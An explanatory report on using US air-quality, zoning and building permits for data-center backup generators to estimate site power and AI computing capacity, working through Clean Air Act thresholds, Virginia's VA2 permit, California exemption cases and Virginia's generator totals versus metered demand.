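# Air-quality, zoning and building permits as records of data-center capacity

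## What permits does a data center need, and why do they describe its power supply?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. New data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) use far more electricity than older ones, and a single building may draw more than 100 megawatts (MW). In the United States, a developer needs several permits before it can build and run a data center, and much of the paperwork is public. One of these is the air permit, which allows its holder to build or run equipment that emits air pollution. The air permit files usually list the number and size of the site's generators.

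Permits that describe a data center's power supply help outsiders estimate its computing capacity. Owners rarely publish how many AI chips a site holds, so outsiders first estimate its electrical power, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips, the computing they can do and the site's total cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public database of AI data centers, lists permits, satellite images and company statements as the group's most useful sources. Federal statistics offer no ready substitute. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Offutt, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would give two federal agencies authority to collect data on data centers' annual electricity use. The bill was still in committee in May 2026.

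### Why a building full of computers needs pollution permits

Data centers hold air permits because their backup generators, unlike their servers, emit exhaust. Operators install rows of these generators, usually diesel, beside the building to keep the data center running when the grid fails. In early 2023 Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (Virginia DEQ) put the number of diesel generators at data centers in Loudoun County alone at about 4,150. *Data Center Siting & Transparency*, a campaign coalition's paper from Virginia Conservation Network, cites agency records showing that by 2026 data centers across the state held air permits for more than 13,000 backup generators.

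Some sites also burn natural gas for their main supply, which is called on-site or behind-the-meter power. This is more attractive where the local utility cannot connect a new customer quickly, and Virginia DEQ names connection constraints as one reason that gas may become more attractive to developers there. In Covington, Georgia, one developer arranged for 33 gas generators, totaling 90 MW, to power a data center until it joins the grid. Rives (2026), in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*, reports that the same site was to have 37 diesel generators as backup.

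To estimate how much pollution such a fleet might cause, an agency needs to know how many engines there are, how large they are and how long they may run. The applicant has to supply those facts, so the air-permit file also describes the data center's power supply, but only the part that burns fuel. An air permit need not cover a grid connection or a bank of batteries, because neither emits anything on site.

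### Who decides what

Separate bodies review different aspects of a new data center. A state or local air agency decides whether to permit the generators. The local zoning board or elected council decides whether the land may be used for a data center, and the building department checks the construction drawings against the building code.

State and local agencies issue most of the air permits that data centers need, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets minimum requirements and approves each state's program, as the EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* explains. States may write stricter rules or organize the work differently, so an outsider who has learned one state's system still has to learn parts of the next.

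In Virginia, the regional offices of the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issue air permits, while counties and cities handle zoning and building permits. DEQ's public list, *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers*, had 195 entries on September 8, 2026, each giving the site's name, registration number, issue date, permit type, and county or city. Anyone who wants the rest of a site's history has to get it from that county or city. The name on an entry may not help much. One entry in Prince William County, for example, is listed under Nova Mango Farms LLC.

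### How the Clean Air Act sorts polluters

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires review before construction under a program called New Source Review. The type of permit a source needs depends on its potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year at full capacity, within any legally binding limits on its use. *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the text of the regulation in the eCFR, counts pollution controls and restrictions on operating hours or fuel as part of a source's design if the government can enforce them.

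A generator's potential emissions are its hourly emissions at full load multiplied by the hours it could run. A generator with no restriction could in principle run all 8,760 hours of the year, and AirKnowledge's *Enforcement of NSR/PSD Requirements*, an EPA training course, tells inspectors to assume this for non-emergency units. That assumption would be unrealistic for emergency generators, and since 1995 EPA guidance has treated 500 hours a year as a reasonable default for them, which an agency may adjust case by case.

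A hypothetical site has 44 diesel generators of 3 MW each, and each emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides (NOx) an hour at full load. NOx is the pollutant that most often determines which permit a generator fleet needs. In 500 hours a year at full load, one generator could emit 20,000 pounds, or 10 US tons, and the fleet could emit 440 tons.

Whether 440 tons is a lot, legally speaking, depends on the industry and the place. Where the air meets federal standards, the general threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. It drops to 100 tons for a list of industries that includes oil refineries, cement plants and large steam-driven power plants. Data centers are not on the list. Where the air fails the federal ozone standard the threshold for NOx starts at 100 tons and falls as the problem gets worse. The invented fleet is over the line everywhere, but its owner can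 get under it by accepting a cap on running hours:

| Air quality at the site | Major-source threshold for NOx (tons a year) | Most whole hours each of the 44 generators could run and stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the standards | 250 | 284 |
| Marginal or moderate ozone problem | 100 | 113 |
| Serious | 50 | 56 |
| Severe | 25 | 28 |
| Extreme | 10 | 11 |

Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* reports that part of Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, still counted as failing the ozone standard in 2026, although officials there were celebrating findings that the air had improved enough to meet it.

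A source at or above the threshold needs a major permit, and one below it needs only a minor permit. Agencies apply the threshold separately to each pollutant, so one site may be major for NOx and minor for soot. A source that would be major but accepts binding limits to stay below the threshold is called a synthetic minor. Applicants have a strong incentive to accept such limits. In a clean-air area, according to EPA's *New Source Review (NSR)* (2015), an applicant for a major permit must install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on the surrounding air, study the effects on soil, vegetation and visibility, and go through public comment. In an area with bad air, the applicant must meet the strictest emission rate that any similar source has achieved, and pay for or find equal cuts in pollution elsewhere. A minor source must meet the state's requirements, which are usually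 much less demanding.

Minor permitting also has simpler forms. For a general permit, an agency writes one set of conditions that applicants with similar equipment can sign up to. A permit by rule sets such conditions in regulation. Texas uses permits by rule for common small sources that meet standard conditions, without reviewing each case.

So the word "minor" is a poor guide to size. The category includes car repair shops and laundromats as well as data centers (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026), and 187 of the 195 permits on Virginia DEQ's list are minor. The 284-hour cap in the example cuts the fleet's potential to emit by more than two fifths, but the site still has 132 MW of generators. Exhaust controls also lower emissions without reducing electrical capacity. For applications received on or after July 1, 2026, Virginia DEQ expects data centers' diesel generators to have catalytic NOx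 controls or an equivalent, so a new fleet may show far fewer tons than an older one of the same capacity. The list of engines, where available, is therefore a better basis for estimating megawatts than the tonnage.

An applicant can also stay below a threshold by counting fewer engines. Federal rules treat emitting equipment as a single source if it belongs to the same industrial grouping, sits on the same or adjacent land and is controlled by the same owner or operator. Each part of that test can be disputed. In Covington, the data center developer owns the diesel generators and a separate power company owns the gas generators, and each has applied for its own minor permit. Rives reports that local groups told the state that both sets of generators serve one facility and need one major permit.

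### From first application to amended permit

The documents that precede a permit are often more useful to an outsider than the permit itself. Developers may talk to the agency before filing anything, and Virginia DEQ recommends doing so before choosing a type of generator. The first formal document is the application, in which the company describes the equipment it wants to install and calculates its emissions. The agency's engineers then conduct a technical review, in which they check those calculations and assess how the new source would affect local air.

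If the agency is leaning toward approval, it prepares a draft permit. Federal rules currently require it to advertise the proposal, make the company's information and the agency's analysis available for inspection (a website is enough), and take comments for 30 days. The EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) confirms that these duties cover minor permits as well as major ones, though older state programs may have a different comment period. The final permit specifies what the company may build, how much it may emit and often how it must operate the equipment.

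When a company adds a building to a campus or swaps one generator model for another, it applies again, and the agency amends or replaces the permit. Virginia DEQ's list shows these repeat applications by giving each entry a registration number for the site and an application number. The January 2026 permit for a group of Amazon buildings in Prince William County has application number 23. A researcher who finds only one document from such a series may be missing several later buildings. Major sources also need an operating permit that contains all their air requirements, known as a Title V permit after the relevant part of the Clean Air Act. Agencies renew it every five years, according to training slides from LADCO (2023), a consortium of air agencies in the Great Lakes region.

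Preconstruction permits are supposed to be issued before building starts, but this doesn't always happen. The rule for major sources forbids a company to "begin actual construction" without a permit, and that phrase covers permanent work on the emitting equipment, such as laying its foundations. Georgia's regulators posted a notice about the Covington project in November 2025, which led a local nonprofit to investigate. In mid-June 2026 the group's president photographed the site, and aerial pictures followed. They showed 36 of the 37 diesel generators already in place, with no air permit, and gas generators being installed beside them. In July the state ordered the gas contractor to stop work.

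Two federal proposals would loosen this sequence. In May 2026 the EPA proposed a new definition of "begin actual construction", which Greenberg Traurig's *Data Centers and Air Quality* says could change the order in which developers build and seek permits. The EPA still listed it as a proposal in October. In July the agency proposed to drop the federal requirement for public notice and comment on minor permits and let states decide. Comments closed on August 21, and at the end of that month the EPA was finalizing the rule. Some states would probably keep taking comments as they do now. Ohio, which takes comments for 30 days on all its New Source Review permits, told the EPA that the change would let it continue, but also welcomed the freedom to do less. The second proposal matters more to anyone who relies on notices to learn of new sites, because nearly all of Virginia's data center permits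 are minor.

### Which megawatts?

A figure in megawatts can refer to several different things, and much of the confusion about data center size comes from mixing them up. To illustrate the differences, suppose the invented site has four buildings. Each has eleven 3 MW generators, ten to carry the building's full load and one in reserve.

A generator's nameplate capacity is the maximum electrical output its maker rates it to produce. The fleet's 44 generators, at 3 MW each, total 132 MW. Four of them are redundant, meaning they provide capacity beyond the load so that the site keeps running if a unit fails. Engineers write this arrangement as "n+1", where n is the number of units the load requires. Most data centers use n+1 or n+2, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Releases Three Air Permitting Guidance Documents*, a summary of DEQ's advice to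 developers. DEQ generally expects the n units to be cleaner models permitted to run outside emergencies, and the spares to be dirtier models permitted to run only in emergencies. If a developer follows that pattern, the permit offers a clue to which generators are spares.

Without the spares, 120 MW remains. If the operator sized the generators to carry everything, this is the facility power, the most electricity that the whole data center can draw, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part available to servers and network equipment. Dividing facility power capacity by IT power capacity gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). This tends to be somewhat higher than the ordinary PUE that companies advertise, which compares energy use averaged over a period, because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

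Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The site's IT power is 100 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and about 86 MW at 1.4. Epoch AI also estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips, so the choice of PUE changes the site's estimated cost by more than $500 million. Treating the 132 MW of nameplate capacity as IT power would overstate the site's computing capacity by a third or more.

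The least certain step is inferring a facility's power from its generators. Operators often size their backup fleet to match peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that some install much less, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. If the 44 generators at the invented site backed up only half its load, it would be a 240 MW facility, but the pollution calculations in its air permit would be the same.

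## What does an air permit for backup generators disclose?

The developer Vantage Data Centers owns VA2, a data center in Sterling, in Loudoun County, Virginia. Virginia DEQ (2023) approved the site's air permit on September 15 of that year. It is a minor permit with 28 pages and 44 numbered conditions, and it covers both the gas turbines that supply the site's main power and the diesel generators that back them up.

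### The equipment list

Near the front is a list of equipment with each unit's reference number, make and model, rated capacity and date of first permit:

| Equipment | Number | Capacity of each (MW) | Total (MW) | Date of first permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators, Caterpillar 3516E | 9 | 2.75 | 24.75 | April 7, 2023 |
| Emergency diesel generators, same model | 40 | 2.75 | 110 | September 15, 2023 |
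| Black-start diesel generators, same model | 2 | 2.75 | 5.5 | September 15, 2023 |
| Gas turbines, Solar SMT-130 | 8 | 16.5 | 132 | September 15, 2023 |

Vantage may run the black-start generators only to start the turbines and for maintenance and testing. All the equipment totals 272 MW, but that figure counts the same load twice, because the emergency diesels take over when the turbines fail. The turbines total 132 MW and the emergency diesels just under 135 MW. These similar capacities suggest that Vantage sized the diesels to replace the whole turbine plant.

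A permit dated April 7, 2023, which the September permit replaced, covered the nine oldest generators. Vantage had applied for everything else a month earlier, on March 6. Anyone who found only the April permit would have counted less than 25 MW of generators, although the agency already had an application for ten times as much.

According to a note under the list, the specifications are informational and not enforceable. The enforceable terms are the limits on running time, fuel and emissions. The listed megawatts are therefore good evidence of what Vantage planned but weaker evidence of what it installed.

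### Limits, tests and notices

Vantage may run the emergency generators when the power supply fails, when the regional grid operator declares an emergency, and for maintenance, testing, training and the initial connection to the site's electrical system. Each diesel generator may run up to 29 hours a year for scheduled maintenance and readiness tests. Each emergency generator may run up to 500 hours a year for all purposes. The 51 diesel generators together may burn up to 685,325 gallons of fuel a year.

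The fuel limit is much tighter than the 500-hour limit. The permit allows each generator to emit 53.48 pounds of NOx an hour and uses an emission factor of 0.277 pounds per gallon of fuel. These figures imply that each generator burns about 193 gallons an hour at full load, so the yearly fuel allowance would run all 51 generators for about 70 hours. Burning the whole allowance would emit 95 tons of NOx, the permit's annual limit. If the 49 emergency generators each ran for 500 hours at full load, they would emit about 655 tons.

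Other conditions require Vantage to produce records that an outsider can look for later. Vantage must test the exhaust of ten of the 51 diesel generators, normally at 90 percent or more of rated capacity, and record their load and fuel consumption. It must tell DEQ when it starts installing generators in each building or construction phase. After connecting them, it must report each engine's make, model, serial number and maximum power. Those notices can confirm which machines arrived and when. The permit lapses if Vantage doesn't begin continuous construction within 18 months, unless DEQ grants an extension.

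The permit does not state how much electricity the servers and cooling equipment will use or which building each generator serves.

### What the application adds

The application file can fill some of these gaps. Virginia DEQ's *Air Permit Form 7 Application* has pages for engines, exhaust stacks, fuel, proposed limits and operating periods. Its checklist of attachments includes a location map, a site plan, emission calculations and air modeling data. Another DEQ checklist calls for manufacturers' specification sheets, the assumptions behind the calculations, and the spreadsheet files.

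Modeling where exhaust will drift requires the position and height of each stack, so the input files can serve as a map of the generators. A researcher can compare that map with the site plan to see how many generators serve each building, then check satellite images to see which ones the developer has installed. However, not every minor source has to submit this modeling.

Building numbers matter because Virginia issues a permit for a whole site. A December 2023 Virginia DEQ permit for Amazon covers four addresses on the same road in Aldie. An application may also cover much less than the developer intends to build. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*, Google applied on June 30, 2026, for 21 generators at one building of Project Skye, a Chesterfield County campus that could eventually have four buildings.

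The form also requires the local government to certify that the project is consistent with its ordinances. The dates in the file help a researcher trace a project's progress. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) dates Loudoun County's updated certification for VA2 to July 6, 2023, ten weeks before the permit. Vantage began building the turbines on November 3 and started normal operation on April 1, 2024. The assessment and the permit give different street numbers, so searching by the registration number, 74242, is safer.

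### Working back from tons to megawatts

Sometimes the equipment list is missing. Google persuaded Oregon's regulator to withhold the generator list for its data centers in The Dalles as a trade secret, as Ehrlich (2026), in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, recounts. An outsider may then have only a pollution limit to work from. The calculation behind such a limit is simple:

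annual NOx = total generator capacity × emissions per kilowatt-hour × permitted hours

Rearranging it gives an estimate of capacity:

total generator capacity = annual NOx ÷ (emissions per kilowatt-hour × permitted hours)

Suppose a permit has a limit of 100 US tons, or 90.7 million grams. If the engines emit 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour and may run for 100 hours a year, each kilowatt of capacity can emit 640 grams a year. Dividing 90.7 million by 640 gives a capacity of about 142,000 kilowatts, or 142 MW.

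The estimate for VA2 is close to the real figure only because two wrong assumptions nearly cancel out. Using the same 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity and 100 hours, its 95-ton limit implies 135 MW, and its diesel generators total 140 MW. At this site, the hourly limit works out at 8.8 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the fuel allowance covers about 70 hours. Correcting only the emission rate lowers the estimate to 98 MW, while correcting only the hours raises it to 193 MW. Keeping the 6.4 grams but using the permit's 500-hour limit would give 27 MW, less than a fifth of the real capacity.

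Two applications that Oil & Gas Watch describes provide a harder test, because their fleets are much larger. The estimates in the last column again assume 6.4 grams and 100 hours:

| Site | Diesel generators | Listed capacity (MW) | Annual NOx limit, granted or proposed (tons) | Capacity estimated from the limit (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage VA2 | 51 | 140 | 95 | 135 |
| Google's Project Raspberry | 129 | 349 | 99 | 140 |
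| AVAIO Digital's Project Hercules | 280 | 840 | 96 | 136 |

The formula gives almost the same answer for all three sites, although the largest fleet has six times the capacity of the smallest. All three emissions limits are just below 100 tons, the point at which Virginia's requirements become more demanding, so the estimate reflects that threshold and has little to do with the number of generators. The formula is also inaccurate for 19 applications that developers filed in spring 2026, ahead of a stricter standard. Those applications total 2.8 gigawatts of generators and 671 tons of NOx, but the formula would give about 0.95 gigawatts, a third of the true figure.

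To estimate capacity from an annual emissions limit, an outsider needs to know the hours and emission rate that the applicant used. At 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, Project Hercules could run its whole fleet for only about 16 hours a year within its limit. The applicant may expect to run the generators very little, or it may have chosen cleaner engines, and the tonnage alone is not enough to determine which.

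### Why the emission rate and hours are hard to guess

The EPA sorts diesel engines into tiers by how much they emit. VA2's diesel generators must have Tier 2 certification, and they have no equipment to clean their exhaust. The certification standard is a poor guide to a permit's hourly limit, because certification tests average an engine's emissions over several loads, while the hourly limit has to hold for each generator under heavy load. Applicants therefore often use a higher figure from the manufacturer, which allows for differences between individual engines.

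Part of the gap comes from whether emissions are calculated per kilowatt-hour of engine output or of electricity. Each VA2 engine produces 4,043 horsepower, or about 3,015 kilowatts, but its generator delivers 2,750 kilowatts of electricity. The same 53.48 pounds an hour is therefore about 8.0 grams per kilowatt-hour of engine output and 8.8 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

Exhaust controls make a much bigger difference. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit and research commission, reports that catalytic systems and Tier 4 engines cut NOx by up to 90 percent. With a 90 percent cut, a 100-ton limit and 100 hours of running would allow about 1,400 MW of generators, so guessing the engine type wrong could change the capacity estimate tenfold.

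Sites with several operating modes add more unknowns. VA2's 95-ton limit covers both the diesel generators and the turbines. Each turbine may emit 1.41 pounds of NOx an hour with its catalyst working and 6.32 pounds without it, for example during startup. If all eight turbines ran all year with working catalysts, they could emit about 49 tons, leaving 46 tons for the diesel generators. That would allow the generators only about 33 hours at full load, instead of 70. A proper calculation has to add up the emissions from each mode, but readers can't tell from a single annual limit how the applicant divided them.

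Fleets that mix Tier 2 and Tier 4 generators create the same difficulty, because both kinds count toward one annual limit. A fuel limit is no more reliable than a tonnage limit as a measure of fleet size. *VA DEQ* (Main, 2026) describes an Amazon permit that provides for up to ten million gallons of diesel a year for 173 generators, or about 58,000 gallons per generator, compared with 13,400 at VA2.

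If the agency has released an hourly limit for the whole fleet, that is a better starting point because nobody has to guess the operating hours. VA2's 51 diesel generators are together allowed to emit about 2,730 pounds of NOx an hour. At 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, that implies 193 MW, 38 percent too high. The error is still large, but it comes from the emission rate alone and wouldn't grow with the number of generators.

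### Permitted emissions and actual use

Even an accurate permit doesn't show how much the generators actually run or emit. In 2023, Virginia's data centers emitted only about 7 percent of what their permits allowed, JLARC found, and most of that came from maintenance testing. Operators typically reported a test of 10 to 30 minutes each month and a longer one each year. Most reported no more than two minor outages per site in the previous two years, and nearly all the outages lasted one to five hours. Low emissions don't mean a data center is idle, because the servers at most sites run on grid power.

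The 7 percent figure is an average for one state in one year, so it shouldn't be applied to a single site. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, cite emissions of 3 to 12 percent of permitted levels at some data centers in Quincy, Washington. VA2 is much further from the average because its turbines run every day. Virginia DEQ calculated that the site emitted 44.7 tons of NOx in 2025, or 47 percent of its limit. The turbines emitted 27.0 tons and the diesel generators 17.7. At the permit's hourly rate, the diesel emissions equal about 13 hours at full load for each generator.

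DEQ published those numbers to rebut an outside health study that had treated the permit limits as actual emissions. DEQ's assessment also gives the turbines' running time, which is more useful for estimating power. The eight turbines ran for a combined 47,768 hours in 2025, so on average between five and six were running at any time. At their rated output they would have supplied about 90 MW, so VA2's average load on turbine power was probably no higher than that.

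One long outage could add substantially to a year's emissions. In July 2026 a power failure led Vantage to run VA2's backup generators for almost 24 hours. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* reports that when a neighbor complained, DEQ's director replied that the agency had no authority to stop this kind of emergency response. If all 49 emergency generators had run at full load for the whole day, they would have emitted about 31 tons of NOx, a third of the site's annual limit. Actual emissions were probably lower, since the site is unlikely to have needed the generators' full output.

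JLARC expects that a data center in a prolonged outage could reach its annual limit within a few days, consistent with the 70 hours that VA2's fuel allowance covers. The commission treats the limit as preventing longer operation even in an emergency, but federal orders can override it. Oil & Gas Watch counted at least six occasions in 2026 when the US Department of Energy authorized the regional grid operator to direct data centers to run their backup generators and allowed them to exceed their permit limits.

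### What Oregon's permits leave out

April Ehrlich, a reporter at Oregon Public Broadcasting, used permits to examine what a long outage would mean for 14 Amazon data centers in the Lower Umatilla Basin in northeast Oregon. Amazon had let the regulator publish its generator details, so Ehrlich could build a database of every unit. Their combined capacity was about 3,700 MW. Oregon's regulator has also compiled a statewide total of 2,482 large generators with a combined capacity of 6,328 MW (Loyd, 2026, *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*).

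The Amazon permits were much less informative about pollution. They set limits for routine maintenance but don't estimate what a site would emit during an outage, and each permit leaves out the neighboring sites that might lose power at the same time. Ehrlich excluded the cleaner Tier 4 generators and asked outside specialists to estimate how many of the rest would run and at what load. The low-end estimate was about 9 tons of NOx an hour if all 14 sites lost power. Multiplying the full 3,700 MW by 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour would have given about 26 tons an hour. An outage estimate therefore depends heavily on the actual load, which the permits don't include.

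Amazon didn't dispute the final arithmetic, but it called the scenario extraordinarily rare. In *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026), the company said that the local utility had never lost power across its whole territory in 89 years, and that Amazon's generators run for about 12 hours a year. Two weeks after Amazon made the point about the utility's record, a wildfire cut power across a neighboring utility's entire territory for about an hour. That outage weakens the argument from one utility's history, though it doesn't make a long regional outage likely.

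Oregon's permits limit fuel to around 700,000 gallons a year for each campus. The 14 sites average 264 MW of generators each. At the rate of fuel use implied by VA2's permit, a site of that size could run for about 38 hours at full load on that allowance, and longer at a lighter load. Ali Mirzakhalili, the state's air quality administrator, told Ehrlich that operators would burn more than the limit in a long emergency and that "we're not going to stop that". The state has enforced running limits at least once, when it fined an Amazon data center in Hermiston for running an emergency generator 50 hours longer than its permit allowed, according to Kiowa County Press' *Data centers are driving demand for gas from Northwest utilities, reports find*.

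It is unclear how Oregon would treat a site that ran its backup generators for days. Loyd, a manager at the state agency, says the agency doesn't regulate emergency operation at sources below the major threshold, but that data centers must still keep their total emissions of each main pollutant under 100 tons a year. At Ehrlich's low-end rate, the average Amazon site in the basin would pass 100 tons of NOx after about six and a half days.

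## How are generators and cooling towers converted into an estimate of computing capacity?

An outsider can estimate a site's computing capacity from a list of its generators in a few steps of arithmetic. But each step depends on an assumption about the site that the outsider often can't confirm from the air permit.

A hypothetical data center has 30 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, arranged in five blocks of six. Any five generators in a block can carry that block's share of the load. Each AI chip in the data center is rated at 1 kW.

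| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 30 × 2.5 MW | 75 MW | The developer installs every generator in the permit |
| Usable backup | 25 × 2.5 MW | 62.5 MW | One generator in each block of six is a spare |
| Facility power | Same as usable backup | 62.5 MW | The generators can carry the whole site, with nothing left over |
| IT power | 62.5 MW ÷ peak PUE of 1.4 or 1.2 | 45 or 52 MW | Cooling and losses are typical for this kind of owner |
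| AI chips | IT power ÷ 1.74 kilowatts | About 26,000 or 30,000 | All the IT power goes to one type of AI chip and its supporting equipment |

The two PUE values are Epoch AI's defaults, which are based partly on published averages. Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its own data centers in 2025.

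The 1.74 kilowatts per chip also comes from Epoch AI. Running a chip rated at 1 kilowatt takes more than 1 kilowatt, because its server also has ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and some of the building's IT equipment sits outside the AI servers. Epoch AI derived a combined factor of 1.74 from the specifications of an Nvidia system with 72 chips. Skipping all these steps and dividing 75 MW by 1 kilowatt would give 75,000 chips, at least two and a half times too many.

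### How many generators are spares?

An equipment list gives the number of generators but usually not how they work together. Thirty 2.5 MW generators could back up 72.5 MW if the whole site has a single spare, but only 50 MW if every block of six has two. Even if a site follows the n+2 pattern that Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) describes as typical, an outsider has to find out whether the two spares serve a block, a building or the whole campus.

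California's records can be used to check this step because developers there have to disclose their generators and their maximum load together. The California Energy Commission licenses fuel-burning power plants of 50 MW or more, and it treats a large data center's backup generators as a power plant. Developers can apply for an exemption if the generating capacity is no more than 100 MW, so they have to show how much power the generators could supply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) gives this exemption as part of the reason all existing data centers in the state use less than 100 MW.

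The California Energy Commission's *Sequoia Committee Proposed Decision* (2020) gives an unusually detailed power breakdown for Sequoia, a four-story data center that C1-Santa Clara proposed beside San Jose's airport. The data halls would have 67.5 MW of IT power, and cooling and other mechanical equipment would need 29 MW on the hottest day in 20 years. The maximum load would therefore be 96.5 MW, with a peak PUE of 1.43, close to Epoch AI's default of 1.4.

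Sequoia's 54 diesel generators, at 2.25 MW each, total 121.5 MW. They are arranged in nine sets of six, and the commission's staff calculated that the full load would require no more than 45 of them, five in each set. Those 45 could supply about 101 MW at their peak rating, and the building's maximum load would use 95 percent of that. Someone who had only the generator list, and who guessed one spare in six and a peak PUE of 1.4, would have estimated 72 MW of IT power, 7 percent too high. Guessing a peak PUE of 1.2 would have given 84 MW, 25 percent too high.

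The choice of rating also affects the estimate. Each Sequoia generator can produce 2.25 MW at its peak but only 1.91 MW continuously. At the continuous rating, the site would need 51 generators to carry its full load, leaving three spares instead of the nine it has at the peak rating. Anyone who finds a single rating in a permit should check which one it is.

In the Sequoia case, Robert Sarvey, an intervenor, argued that the California Energy Commission had to count the generators' full nameplate capacity of 121.5 MW, which would have ruled out the exemption. The committee hearing the case disagreed, reasoning that generators with no connection to the grid can't produce more than the building draws, and that the building's electrical equipment would cap its demand at 96.5 MW. It also proposed to forbid the owner to raise demand above that figure without going back to the commission. *Sequoia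 Backup Generating Facility*, the commission's July 2021 notice of determination, still describes a project with 54 generators.

Other Californian projects show a similar relationship. The California Energy Commission exempted CA3, a Vantage data center in Santa Clara with 40 main generators and four "house" generators for redundant cooling equipment and building services. It also considered Equinix's Great Oaks South in San José, and in 2026 it was reviewing a project in Inyokern, Kern County. The City of San José describes a data center with 224 small natural gas generators instead of diesel ones.

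| Project | Generators | Installed capacity (MW) | Maximum load (MW) | Load as a share of installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 54 × 2.25 MW | 121.5 | 96.5 | 79% |
| Vantage CA3 | 44 × 2.75 MW | 121 | 96 | 79% |
| Inyokern | 40 × 3 MW | 120 | 99 | 83% |
| Great Oaks South | 36 × 3.25 MW and 3 × 0.5 MW | 118.5 | 99 | 84% |
| San José gas project | 224 × 0.45 MW | 100.8 | 99 | 98% |

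At the four diesel sites, the maximum load is about 80 percent of installed capacity. The gas project has almost no reserve at its maximum load, only the equivalent of four small engines. Its lower expected load of 77 MW would leave almost a quarter of the generators spare. The owner also plans to use the generators for purposes other than outages, including reducing the site's demand on the grid.

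These are all design loads, so they test the allowance for redundancy but not how much power the buildings actually use. They are also all between 96 and 99 MW, just under the exemption's limit. A developer who trimmed a project's load to qualify might have kept more generators than the smaller load required, so the 80 percent figure may not apply in states without such a limit.

### Business Insider's shortcut

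In 2025 the news outlet Business Insider applied a simpler formula to generator permits it had collected from around the country. It assumed that a data center's maximum power use is 50 to 80 percent of its generator capacity and that its average use is half of the maximum, or 25 to 40 percent of generator capacity. This produced a national estimate of 149.6 to 239.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

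Dividing Business Insider's annual totals by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 17.1 to 27.3 gigawatts (GW). These figures are 25 and 40 percent of about 68 GW, so the generators in the permits must have totaled about 68 GW. The whole width of the range comes from the choice of percentages. Business Insider made no separate allowance for generators that had not been installed.

Amazon objected to estimating its electricity use from generator permits. The California files offer some support for the formula, since their maximum load of about 80 percent matches the top of Business Insider's range. However, a formula that works for one building's design can still fail when applied to every permit in a state. Virginia has enough records of both generators and electricity demand to test this.

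### Why Virginia's generators exceed its demand

Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, an environmental group's survey of air permits, counts around 10,500 permitted generators at Virginia data centers, with an average capacity of 2.5 MW and a total of about 26 GW. State figures for Loudoun County support that average. In an article published by The BayNet, Virginia DEQ put the county's total in September 2025 at 5,447 generators with more than 13.6 GW of capacity, or about 2.5 MW each.

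Virginia Conservation Network, citing the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, puts the operating capacity of the state's data centers at over 10 GW in 2026, a little under 40 percent of Sierra Club's 26 GW generator total. Redundancy explains part of the difference. If the load is 80 percent of generator capacity, as at the Californian diesel sites, 10 GW of data centers would need 12.5 GW of generators. That leaves about 14 GW of permitted generators unexplained.

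Different assumptions shrink the remainder but don't eliminate it. If the 10 GW refers to IT power, the facilities could draw 14 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4 and would need 17.5 GW of generators. With two spares in every block of six, they would need 21 GW. That would still leave about 5 GW, a fifth of all the permitted capacity.

Most of the remainder probably belongs to buildings that have permits but are not finished. Virginia DEQ's guidelines describe phased construction as routine for data centers. On the agency's September 2026 list, 16 entries from that year have application number 1, which suggests a first permit for the site. Few of those sites could have been running with a full set of generators by September. Oil & Gas Watch also found that developers were hurrying to apply before the state's stricter generator standard took effect on July 1, 2026.

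The growth in permits also reflects developers' plans much more than electricity use at the time. JLARC counted about 8,000 permitted generators in late 2024, and agency records showed more than 13,000 by June 2026. At 2.5 MW each, the extra 5,000 would add 12.5 GW. Stan Blackwell, who runs the data center practice at Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, forecast in *Data Center Forecasting* (2025) that the utility's data center demand would rise by only about 1.2 GW between 2024 and 2026. His forecast draws on more than 11 years of metered customer data.

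Even a finished data center may draw much less than its capacity. The local utility NOVEC (2025) distinguishes a building's contracted capacity, the rating of its electrical service, from its metered demand. By July 2025, Dominion's data center customers had signed service agreements for 8,885 MW of capacity in that year, but Blackwell expected them to draw 4,149 MW. Data center companies want the electrical infrastructure in place before they need it. Blackwell says cloud companies typically take three to five years to grow into their capacity, and colocation companies, which rent space to other businesses, take five to seven.

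The *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) from PJM, the regional grid operator, puts data center load in the Dominion zone at 4,970 MW during the July 2025 peak. The zone covers Dominion, NOVEC and some smaller suppliers, and contains most of Virginia's data centers. The utilities' own figures are consistent with this. Blackwell (2026) gives a 2025 peak of 4 GW for Dominion, and NOVEC reported a data center load of about 1.3 GW.

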